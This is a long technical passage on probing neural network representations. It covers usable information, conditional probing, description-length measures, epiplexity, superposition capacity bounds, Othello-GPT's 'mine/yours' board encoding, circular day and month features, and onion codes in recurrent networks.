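Pimentel and colleagues mention one possible exception to the lack of a definition for ease of extraction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the formula for mutual information but limit who may do the predicting. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. Each probe f turns a vector R into probabilities for the values of the attribute T. The V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that any probe in the family can reach, with or without the vector:

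H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](T)

H_V(T) = the same minimum for probes that receive no vector

The V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Xu and colleagues require every family to include probes whose predictions don't depend on the vector, so access to the vector can't make the family's best predictions worse. V-information is therefore never negative, and it is zero if R and T are independent. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, V-information is proportional to R², the usual score for predicting a quantity, so some familiar probe scores already measure usable information for a particular family.

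The square of four points shows how computation can increase V-information. A network stores a in x and b in y, all four combinations are equally likely, and T is the XOR of a and b. The best linear probe with probabilistic outputs assigns probability ½ to each value of T on every input, so H_V(T | R) is 1 bit and the V-information is zero. Suppose the next layer adds a third number, the product xy. A linear probe can then compute the score x + y − 2xy − ½, which is positive exactly when the XOR is 1. Scaling up the probe's weights makes its average surprisal as small as we like, so V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

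This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, which assumes a reader who can already perform any computation. V-information can rise only if the layer performs a computation that the probes cannot. If every probe in V could first compute xy, adding it to the vector would not increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has almost no usable information for ordinary language-processing software until it is decrypted. The same reasoning resolves the puzzle of the cat photograph, since the later layers of an image network make information about cats usable for a linear probe that could not use it in the pixels.

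Usable information also depends on direction, while mutual information is the same both ways. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. For probes with limited computing time, the input of such a function carries much more usable information about the output than the output does about the input.

In practice, mutual information is also notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors, whereas Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating V-information. For typical families, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for more flexible families.

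The dispute about probe complexity looks like a disagreement about which family V to use. Pimentel and colleagues want the largest family because they want to measure mutual information. Hewitt and Liang prefer a small one because they want to know what is available without much further processing. Neither measurement is wrong, but a report that an attribute is "extractable" is incomplete unless it specifies V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same framework to compare networks, and notes that a representation can hold a lot of information about a label but little that is usable if its form is highly nonlinear.

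### Measuring what a representation adds

Researchers often compare a probe on a deep layer with a probe on the context-free word vectors by subtracting one score from the other, which can hide what the deep layer has gained. Suppose an attribute consists of two independent bits, the first determined by the word's identity and the second by its context. The word vectors B carry only the first bit. A deep layer R carries only the second, because it has incorporated the context but no longer holds the word's identity in a usable form. Each has 1 bit of usable information, so the difference is zero, even though R supplies the bit that B lacks.

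Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe the baseline as well. In the notation above, they measure

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

which is the drop in surprise when a probe that already has B also receives R. In the example this is 1 bit. Applying the method to real networks, Hewitt and colleagues found that parts of speech remain accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. This agrees with the high selectivity of ELMo's second layer, where probes relied less on the word's identity.

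Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a related quantity, the information in BERT's vectors minus the information in the word alone. For unlimited probes, this subtraction gives the same result as conditioning on the word, because BERT's vector determines the word. The results can differ for a limited probe, which may be unable to recover the word from the vector. In their experiments on labelling grammatical relations, the estimated gain over fastText's context-free vectors was positive in all eleven languages but never exceeded about 12 per cent of the labels' entropy.

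### Counting the data a probe needs

V-information is defined by the best probe in the family and does not account for how many labelled examples it takes to find that probe. Voita and Titov account for this by treating probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, a suitable code can send that label in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make shorter messages. Bob also needs the probe, and sending its weights would take additional bits.

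The online code avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a first small block of labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, starting from the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. If t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total length in bits is

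L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Voita and Titov train on 0.1 per cent of the data first, then on 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, roughly doubling each time.

Suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels and two representations, A and B. A probe trained on 400 examples reaches the same accuracy on both and needs 0.1 bits to encode each label. 100 examples are enough to reach this performance on A, but the probe improves more slowly on B.

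| Labels sent | Bits per label, A | Total, A | Bits per label, B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 40 |
| All | | 170 | | 330 |

A comparison of final accuracies would find no difference, but sending the labels takes almost twice as many bits with B.

On real data, description length distinguished real labels from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. Using the probe with two hidden layers from Hewitt and Liang's study, Voita and Titov obtained 93.7 per cent accuracy for real parts of speech from ELMo's word vectors and 96.3 per cent for the random control labels. Judged by accuracy, the vectors would seem to encode the random labels better. But the online code needed 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs,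 accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, and description length never did. Description length also showed a wider gap than accuracy between trained and untrained networks. Encoding the labels for grammatical relations took 74 kilobits with ELMo's first trained layer, 106 with the random layer and 175 with the word vectors.

They checked these results with a different code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that don't save more bits than they add. On the first contextual layer, it shrank the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the control labels. This partly answers the dispute over complexity, because the experimenter no longer has to pick the probe's size by hand. But Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that a code for the weights depends on a prior, an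 assumption about which weights are likely, and that a researcher can pick a prior to favour a particular kind of probe. The online code also depends on the design of the probe and on how Alice and Bob train it.

The total also depends on the size of the dataset. In the example, A compresses the labels by a factor of 4.7 and B by 2.4. With 7,200 more labels at 0.1 bits each, the factors would be 9.0 and 7.6, and the representations would look much more similar. To remove this effect, we can subtract the number of bits needed to encode all the labels with the fully trained probe. That leaves 90 bits for A and 250 for B, regardless of how many labels are added.

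### Does ease of extraction predict what a model learns to rely on?

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether description length is related to a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned language models, or trained them further on a specific task, using data in which two features usually appeared together. One feature defined the right answer, and the other was spurious, meaning that it just happened to accompany the first. A model could do well on most of the training examples by relying on either feature.

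Before fine-tuning, they measured how easy each feature was to extract, using Voita and Titov's method. They also varied how many training examples contained the spurious feature without the real one, since a model can learn only from such examples that the spurious feature is unreliable. Models were more likely to rely on the real feature when it was easy to extract relative to the spurious one, and they needed more examples with only the spurious feature when the real one was harder to extract. The correlations were statistically significant for both artificial and natural language data.

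This helps to explain why models often followed crude shortcuts after fine-tuning, even though probes could find rich grammatical information in them. The shortcuts were easier to extract than the grammatical information. The result concerns what a model comes to rely on after more training, not whether it already uses an extractable attribute. Researchers test the latter by removing the attribute from the activations.

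### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend these ideas into a general theory of what an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. They consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of the selected program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. In a conditional version, which applies to probing, the program predicts one variable from another, such as a label from an image.

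An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows why a single number is not enough. They trained language models on cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each on or off, changes step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. The starting row determines that state, so the answer is fully present in the input. Under rule 15 the models learned to predict it almost at once, so there was little structure to learn and little randomness left. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and the answer looked like pure noise. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, which corresponds to high epiplexity. An attribute that is fully present can therefore be easy to extract, slow to extract or, with a given amount of computation, impossible to extract.

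Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity as the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. The 90 and 250 bits in the example above are such areas. In 2020, Whitney and colleagues proposed a similar subtraction, called surplus description length, to score representations. A low value is better for extracting an attribute, because the probe has little left to learn. Finzi and colleagues instead look for datasets with high values, from which a model can learn a lot. They describe their estimate as heuristic. A more rigorous method, which trains a second network on the outputs of the first, usually gives values several times smaller but ranks datasets in a similar order.

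V-information limits the time a probe may take to make a prediction but not the time needed to find the probe, so the best probe in V may be one that no realistic training would reach. Epiplexity applies one time limit to both finding the probe and predicting with it.

A measure of total structure does not show whether a particular attribute is extractable. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, trained small language models on two artificial datasets. One had rich background patterns and a rare cue for the label that probes would later predict. The other had simple backgrounds and a frequent cue. A score inspired by epiplexity ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, but in two of them probes were more accurate on the model trained on the second. Li's score is mainly the negative of the lowest validation loss, whereas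 Finzi and colleagues use the area under the training curve, so the experiment does not test their estimate. But Finzi and colleagues also point out that a model can absorb a lot of structure unrelated to the task, and this applies to both measures.

### Predicting where a probe will succeed

All of these measures require labels and a trained probe. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) tried to predict where in a model an attribute is extractable, using neither. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation at an early layer into the words the model is disposed to produce. The lens relies on how small changes at that layer affect the last layer on average. For each attribute, they listed related words. The attribute's "loudness" at a given layer and token is the logarithm of the total probability that the lens assigns to these words.

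The test used two language models that reasoned in writing about how to move through a grid. Probes had to predict which of four directions the model would choose if it had to answer at that point, so chance was 0.25. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on randomly chosen tokens scored 0.751 on the loudest tokens and 0.655 on random ones. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the scores were 0.432 and 0.347. Louder tokens still gave higher scores after all direction words, such as "left", were removed along with the two tokens on either side, so those words do not fully explain the difference.

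Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer gave 0.800 and the best one 0.818, and Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that picking a middle layer would have worked about as well. The lens also does not replace the probe. When they used it directly to name the direction, it scored 0.266 at the same model's loudest layer, barely above chance. The method, which they call a work in progress, also requires an attribute that a list of words can express, which is easy for directions but harder for something like the grammatical relation between two words. The score it predicts is still the accuracy of particular probes trained on a particular amount of data.

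## What does linear readability show, and what does it miss?

Whether an attribute counts as extractable depends on the family of probes, and researchers usually choose linear ones. They do so partly because a linear probe has less capacity to memorise labels, and partly because it performs the same arithmetic as a single unit in the network's next layer.

### The single-step argument

In a typical layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of the incoming activations plus a constant, and then applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU:

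output = ReLU(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b)

The expression in brackets has the same form as a linear probe's score. If a linear probe can read an attribute, a unit with the same weights would respond to it, and later layers could use that unit's output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such attributes "linearly accessible" in *Toy Models of Superposition* and note that a network could not pick out a non-linearly represented attribute in a single step.

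In the square of four points, one unit can respond to a, but no single unit can compute the XOR of a and b. Two units followed by a weighted sum can, because ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) equals the XOR at every corner. A network can therefore still use an attribute that no linear probe can read, but doing so takes at least one more step.

Elhage and colleagues also expect linear representations to be common in trained networks, because weighted sums make up most of the computation. They suggest that non-linear formats are generally inefficient, but describe this as an intuition. The argument shows only that the next layer could read an attribute. A researcher can fit a linear probe for any attribute with labels, but a layer of 2,000 units computes only 2,000 weighted sums, so a successful probe may not match anything the network computes.

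### Writing an attribute and reading it

The single-step argument concerns how a layer reads attributes. How the network writes them into the activations is a separate matter, although researchers often treat the two as equivalent. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each its own definition. Let z be the list of the attributes' strengths for a given text. In a linear representation, the activations f are then

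f = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here aᵢ is the fixed vector for attribute i, which Garg and colleagues call its representation vector, and the matrix A has these vectors as its columns. Linear accessibility means that every attribute also has a probe vector bᵢ that recovers its strength with an error below some tolerance ε:

|bᵢ · f − zᵢ| < ε

The dot product bᵢ · f is the sum of the activations weighted by the entries of bᵢ.

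The two vectors of an attribute can differ even in two dimensions. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), at an angle of 45 degrees. A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 gives

f = 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3)

If we use cat's representation vector as the probe, we get 5, because happy also contributes to the first coordinate. The probe (1, −1) gives the right answer, 5 − 3 = 2, because it is orthogonal to happy's representation vector: 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Likewise, the probe (0, 1) is orthogonal to cat's representation vector and gives 3 for happy.

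This affects anyone who uses a probe's direction to edit activations. Adding cat's probe vector (1, −1) to f raises the cat reading by 2 but also lowers the happy reading by 1. Adding cat's representation vector (1, 0) raises the cat reading by 1 and doesn't change the happy reading.

Garg and colleagues construct a higher-dimensional case in which the probes recover every attribute even though each probe vector is almost orthogonal to its own attribute's representation vector. All the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction, and so do all the probe vectors. This arrangement needs long vectors. If all the vectors have length 1 and the error is close to zero, each probe vector must nearly coincide with its representation vector, and different attributes must have nearly orthogonal directions. So without information about length, a small angle between two probe vectors does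 not show that the network represents their attributes similarly.

### How many attributes fit in one layer?

Suppose we add a third attribute, "question", with the representation vector (0, 1). Texts that have just one attribute, at strength 1, now give (1, 0) for cat, (1, 1) for happy and (0, 1) for question. A non-linear probe can recover the strength of cat exactly by distinguishing the three points. An exact linear probe for cat would have to score 1 on the first point and 0 on the other two. But (1, 1) is the sum of the other two points, so its score must be the sum of their scores, which is 1. The best linear probe is off by a third on each text. So no linear probe recovers the exact strength of cat, even though the representation is linear.

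If a text can have two attributes at once, a text with both cat and question is at (1, 1), the same point as a text with only happy, so no method can tell them apart. How much a layer can store therefore depends on the number of dimensions d, the number of attributes m, and the largest number k of attributes active in one text. In the example, d is 2 and m is 3, and the attributes can be recovered only if k is 1. Researchers call it superposition when a representation has more attributes than dimensions.

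Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions are needed when k is much smaller than m. The answers below leave out constant factors, which in the linear case depend on the tolerated error.

| Method of recovery | Enough dimensions | Necessary dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | k log(m/k) | |
| Linear probes | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, an older field of mathematics. Its method picks the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activations. With suitable representation vectors, this list matches the true strengths exactly. Doubling k roughly doubles the number of dimensions this method needs, but roughly quadruples the number linear probes need.

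The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, so a representation can contain an enormous number of them. For a million attributes, with ten active at once and an error below 0.5, the construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 22,000 dimensions. A trillion attributes would need only twice as many. If 20 of the million attributes could be active at once, the construction would need four times the original 22,000 dimensions.

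### Where the square comes from

Substituting f = Az into the probe's reading gives

bᵢ · f = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The first term is the signal, and the others are interference from attributes the probe isn't meant to measure. Up to k interference terms can be active at once, and in the worst case they all shift the reading in the same direction. Keeping each dot product bᵢ · aⱼ below ε/k is enough to keep the total interference below ε.

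Random vectors achieve this. If each of the d entries is +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, every vector has length 1 and the dot product of two different vectors is typically around 1/√d. Bringing that below ε/k requires d to be around k²/ε², which explains the square. The factor log m appears because the limit must hold for every pair of attributes at once. The same vectors can be used for both writing and reading.

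Garg and colleagues show that no other arrangement does much better by putting all the dot products bᵢ · aⱼ into an m-by-m table. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. The vectors have d entries each, so the table's rank (its number of independent rows) is at most d. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, any sufficiently large group of attributes contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k.

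A single interfering pair doesn't contradict the assumption, since the probe's error might still be within ε. Garg and colleagues draw a graph that connects every interfering pair. Turán's theorem sets a minimum number of connections for a graph in which every large group contains one, and it implies that some probe interferes with at least 2k attributes. At least k of these push the probe's reading in the same direction, so a text that activates those k attributes gives an error above ε, which contradicts the assumption. The same bound holds if the probe only has to give a yes-or-no answer. It also holds if the probe adds a constant and applies a function such as ReLU, so it covers the units of a next layer.

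These are guarantees for the worst combination of k attributes. If the active attributes push a reading up and down at random, most of the interference cancels, and the total grows like √k instead of k. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k is enough if linear recovery only has to succeed with high probability. How much worse linear recovery does in practice therefore depends on whether real texts often combine attributes that interfere in the same direction.

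### Othello

All these results take the list of attributes as given. Experiments on the board game Othello show how much depends on that list. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the lines of opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million random legal games. The model received only sequences of moves, such as "E3", without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. The rate was still only 0.02 per cent for a model trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

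Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board position from the model's activations, labelling each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares, not much better than 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7 per cent, but it stayed above 25 per cent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the non-linear probe reported a changed board, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. They concluded that the model had a non-linear representation of the board.

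Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they used "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. These are the accuracies, in per cent, at four of the eight depths they tested:

| Probe and labels | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
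| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

About 53 per cent of the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76 per cent, so the linear probes for black and white had probably learned very little about colour.

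The reason is the XOR from the square of four points. Let p be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when p × t is +1 and white when it is −1. If the model writes p along some direction, that direction means "black" on one move and "white" on the next, and a linear probe trained on all moves cannot tell which applies. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, reports that a linear probe trained only on every other move became nearly perfect, and that it worked fairly well on the remaining moves once its output was reversed. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probe had computed the XOR itself, from whose disc it was and whose turn it was. (Some networks do make certain XORs linearly readable, but this one apparently did not.)

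One could defend any claim of linearity by relabelling the attribute until a linear probe succeeds, so the new labels need independent support. Nanda and colleagues found that some of the model's attention heads, the parts that copy information between positions, attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. They also made simple edits, adding the "mine" direction to the activations to change a disc's owner, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. On average, 0.10 predicted moves were wrong for the edited board, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the more complicated method of Li and colleagues. The rules of Othello are also the same for both colours, so one set of computations on "mine" and "yours" can serve both players.

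Linearity also helped trace which parts of the model produce its representation of the board. Because the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of the model's parts, a linear probe's score splits into one contribution from each part. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer write "this square has been played" in a direction almost exactly opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite. But the board does not explain all of the model's behaviour. Late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board, perhaps because simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty.

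The hypothesis had passed a real test, since experts had disagreed about the outcome. According to Nanda, Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, had predicted a linear representation beneath the non-linear one, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a truly non-linear one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, reported that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached between 90.8 and 99.5 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer.

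A failed linear probe shows that the attribute, as labelled, is not linearly readable, but a closely related attribute may still be. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Their example is gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a model that computes gravity has a unit whose activation equals the squared distance, we could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and we would have no reason to prefer either description from the activations alone.

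### Circles

Some attributes seem to have no natural relabelling as a single quantity. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, and that the months form a circle too. The researchers found these circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and looked at the shape the activations made within each group.

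If Monday is day 0, the position of day n on the circle is

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

On the circle of days, the first coordinate is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it cannot distinguish those two. A tilted axis can give all seven days different values, but not in calendar order, because the values must rise along one side of the circle and fall along the other. Reading a day's position takes two linear probes, one for each coordinate. A single linear probe can still detect any one day, such as Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any corner of a seven-sided figure from the other six. But seven successful probes of this kind, one per day, would not show that the days form a cycle.

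Two unrelated attributes can together fill a plane, so a representation that fills a plane may not encode a single two-dimensional attribute. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test as a single feature, since they could vary independently. The circles scored well on approximate versions of the test.

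The circle makes date arithmetic easy because adding two days means moving two sevenths of the way around it. Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average, the answers shifted towards those for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get, so having the circle does not show that a model can use it for this task.

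Engels and colleagues say that circular representations are linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat plane, but not in the sense of being a single direction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the mean of a distribution. The best probe direction rotated as the mean changed, so probing it took at least two dimensions.

### The onion code

Two linear probes are enough to read a circular code, but some codes can't be read with any number of them. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. These networks read one symbol at a time and carry a single vector forward, so at the end of the input this vector must hold the whole sequence. The smallest networks repeated at least 95 per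 cent of the sequences without error.

In simplified form, their vector is

h = s₁e(first symbol) + s₂e(second symbol) + s₃e(third symbol) + …

A symbol has the same vector e at every position, and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃, ... shrink quickly, for example from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, so the size of a symbol's contribution marks its position. The number 372 stores three digits similarly. To read the 7, we must first identify the 3 and subtract 300, and no linear function of the number gives the middle digit of every three-digit number. The network likewise outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, subtracts that contribution and moves on to the next symbol, which Csordás and colleagues compare to peeling an onion.

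They tested three accounts of the code by trying to change one or more symbols in the stored sequence. In the first, each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. In the second, each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own subspace. The third is the onion code. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the intended sequence.

| Size of the vector | Position subspaces | Pair subspaces | Onion |
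|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Onion edits also worked on the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so their success alone does not show which code a network uses. The case for an onion code in the smallest networks also depends on the failure of both linear accounts. Probes supported the same conclusion. On networks of size 64, neither linear probes nor ordinary non-linear probes that predicted all the symbols at once could decode the sequence. Only probes that fed each decoded symbol back in before reading the next one succeeded.

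The simplified code is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position, so it satisfies the equation f = Az. But it is not linearly accessible, because the vectors for "c in first place" and "c in second place" are parallel, so no probe vector can respond to one and be orthogonal to the other. Csordás and colleagues count the onion code as a counterexample to linear representation because they require different attributes to have different directions.

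Csordás and colleagues suggest that the onion code saves space. Giving every symbol in every position its own direction would take almost 300 directions in a 64-dimensional vector, whereas the onion code needs only 30. The code suits tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order, but not tasks that may need any item at any time. They did not test for it in transformers, so their result shows that training can produce such a code but leaves open how common such codes are in language models.

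### Is the linear representation hypothesis falsifiable?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent attributes as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. The survey distinguishes a strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The circles and the onion code contradict the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a similar claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that single directions approximate many attributes well.

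Many findings support the weak version, including those on Othello, film-review sentiment and the latitude of places. But Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute it, since its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". Revising the hypothesis to fit new findings also risks making it harder to refute. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates the weak version as the claim that activations are sums of points from nearly orthogonal shapes, only some of which are straight rays. This allows for circles but rules out fewer possible findings.

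Lee and colleagues propose a way to make the claim that an attribute is linearly represented specific. A researcher first fixes the model, the location in it, the attribute, the dataset, a measure of error and a tolerance. The attribute is linearly represented at that location if some weighted sum of the activations there, plus a constant, predicts it with an average error within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the Othello model linearly represents "mine or yours" at the fourth depth, but not "black or white". Lee and colleagues treat whether the model uses the attribute as a separate claim.

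This definition can be tested, but it defines only linear readability. It does not require the activations to be a sum of attribute vectors. It also sets no baseline, so even Hewitt and Liang's untrained layers would satisfy it for parts of speech with the same tolerance.

Existing theory also explains little about the specific form. Proofs that training favours linear directions apply to the last layer, where the model uses weighted sums to turn activations into next-word predictions. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues know of no explanation. It is also unclear why only some attributes are linear. Lee and colleagues point to experiments by Merullo's group on two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear map could turn a country's representation into that of its capital but failed for companies and their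 chief executives. The maps tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data, although this correlation does not show that frequency is the cause.

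## Can an attribute be linearly readable without being encoded as such?

Lee and colleagues' definition of linear representation requires only that a weighted sum of the activations predict an attribute closely enough. This can happen even if the network does not use the attribute. The network may encode a different attribute that usually has the same value. The activation vector may have so many coordinates that a probe can fit any labels. Or the network may make the attribute readable as a side effect of computing something else. Testing the probe on new inputs detects only the second case, in which the probe has memorised its labels.

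### Reading a correlated attribute

Suppose a network encodes attribute B and nothing else that helps predict A, but A and B have the same value in 90 per cent of inputs. A linear probe trained to predict A can read B instead. It will be right on 90 per cent of new inputs and wrong on the rest, where A and B differ. A is therefore partly present, extractable and linearly readable on this data, although the network does not distinguish it from B. On test data where A and B agree only half the time, the same probe scores 50 per cent.

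New inputs from the original source do not reveal the problem, because A and B agree just as often in them. A control task with random labels doesn't reveal it either, because B does help predict A. The researcher needs inputs where A and B differ, and so has to think of B first. For example, China has many large cities, so unless the researcher balances the data, a probe for the truth of statements about cities may do well by detecting the word "China". If A and B agree on every available input, no score on those inputs can show which one the probe detects.

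Several weak correlations can add up to a strong one. If eleven attributes each agree with A on 70 per cent of inputs, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 92 per cent of the time. The probe can compute this vote, because it is a weighted sum with equal weights and a threshold. It then scores well on A even though no single attribute in the network agrees with A nearly as often.

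### How many labellings can a linear probe fit?

A probe can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. There are 2ⁿ ways to give n points yes-or-no labels. In 1965, Thomas Cover published a theorem that counts how many of them a flat boundary can separate. For a linear probe with a constant, in d dimensions, the number is

C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d) ]

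where "n−1 choose i" is the number of ways to pick i things out of n−1. The points must be in general position, which here means that no d + 1 of them lie on one flat boundary. In two dimensions, this rules out three points on a line.

In *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, Orhan (2014) derives the count by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates a labelling of the first n points can also pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, d−1) of the old labellings extend in two ways. This gives C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating the step leads to the formula.

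For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings, all except XOR and its opposite. For four points in general position in three dimensions, it gives all 16, since 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

A linear probe on d coordinates can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points, and exactly half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. When d is large, the fraction it can fit drops sharply around 2(d + 1) points. With 5,120 coordinates, a probe can fit every labelling of 5,121 points and half the labellings of 10,242 points, but fewer than one in a billion when there are 10% more points than that.

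Only held-out accuracy is therefore evidence about the attribute. The exact numbers apply to points in general position, and real activations may have more structure. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020), in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, call the theorem a milestone but note that its approach has been hard to extend.

### How a small interaction makes XOR linear

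Held-out accuracy does not rule out side effects of other computation. As the square of four points showed, a linear probe can compute the XOR, a + b − 2ab, once the product ab has its own coordinate. A small multiple of the product is enough. If a network writes a into x and b into y, and also happens to write εab into a third coordinate, z, the probe can use the score

x + y − (2/ε)z − ½

which is positive exactly when the XOR is 1. Without noise, any ε other than zero is enough, however small.

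Noise limits how small the interaction can be. If ε is 0.1, the probe multiplies z by 20, along with any noise in it. Random noise in z with a standard deviation of 0.01 makes the probe wrong about 0.6 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A probe that ignores z would do better. The score x + y − ½ computes "a or b", which matches the XOR at three of the four corners, so it is right 75 per cent of the time if the four combinations are equally common.

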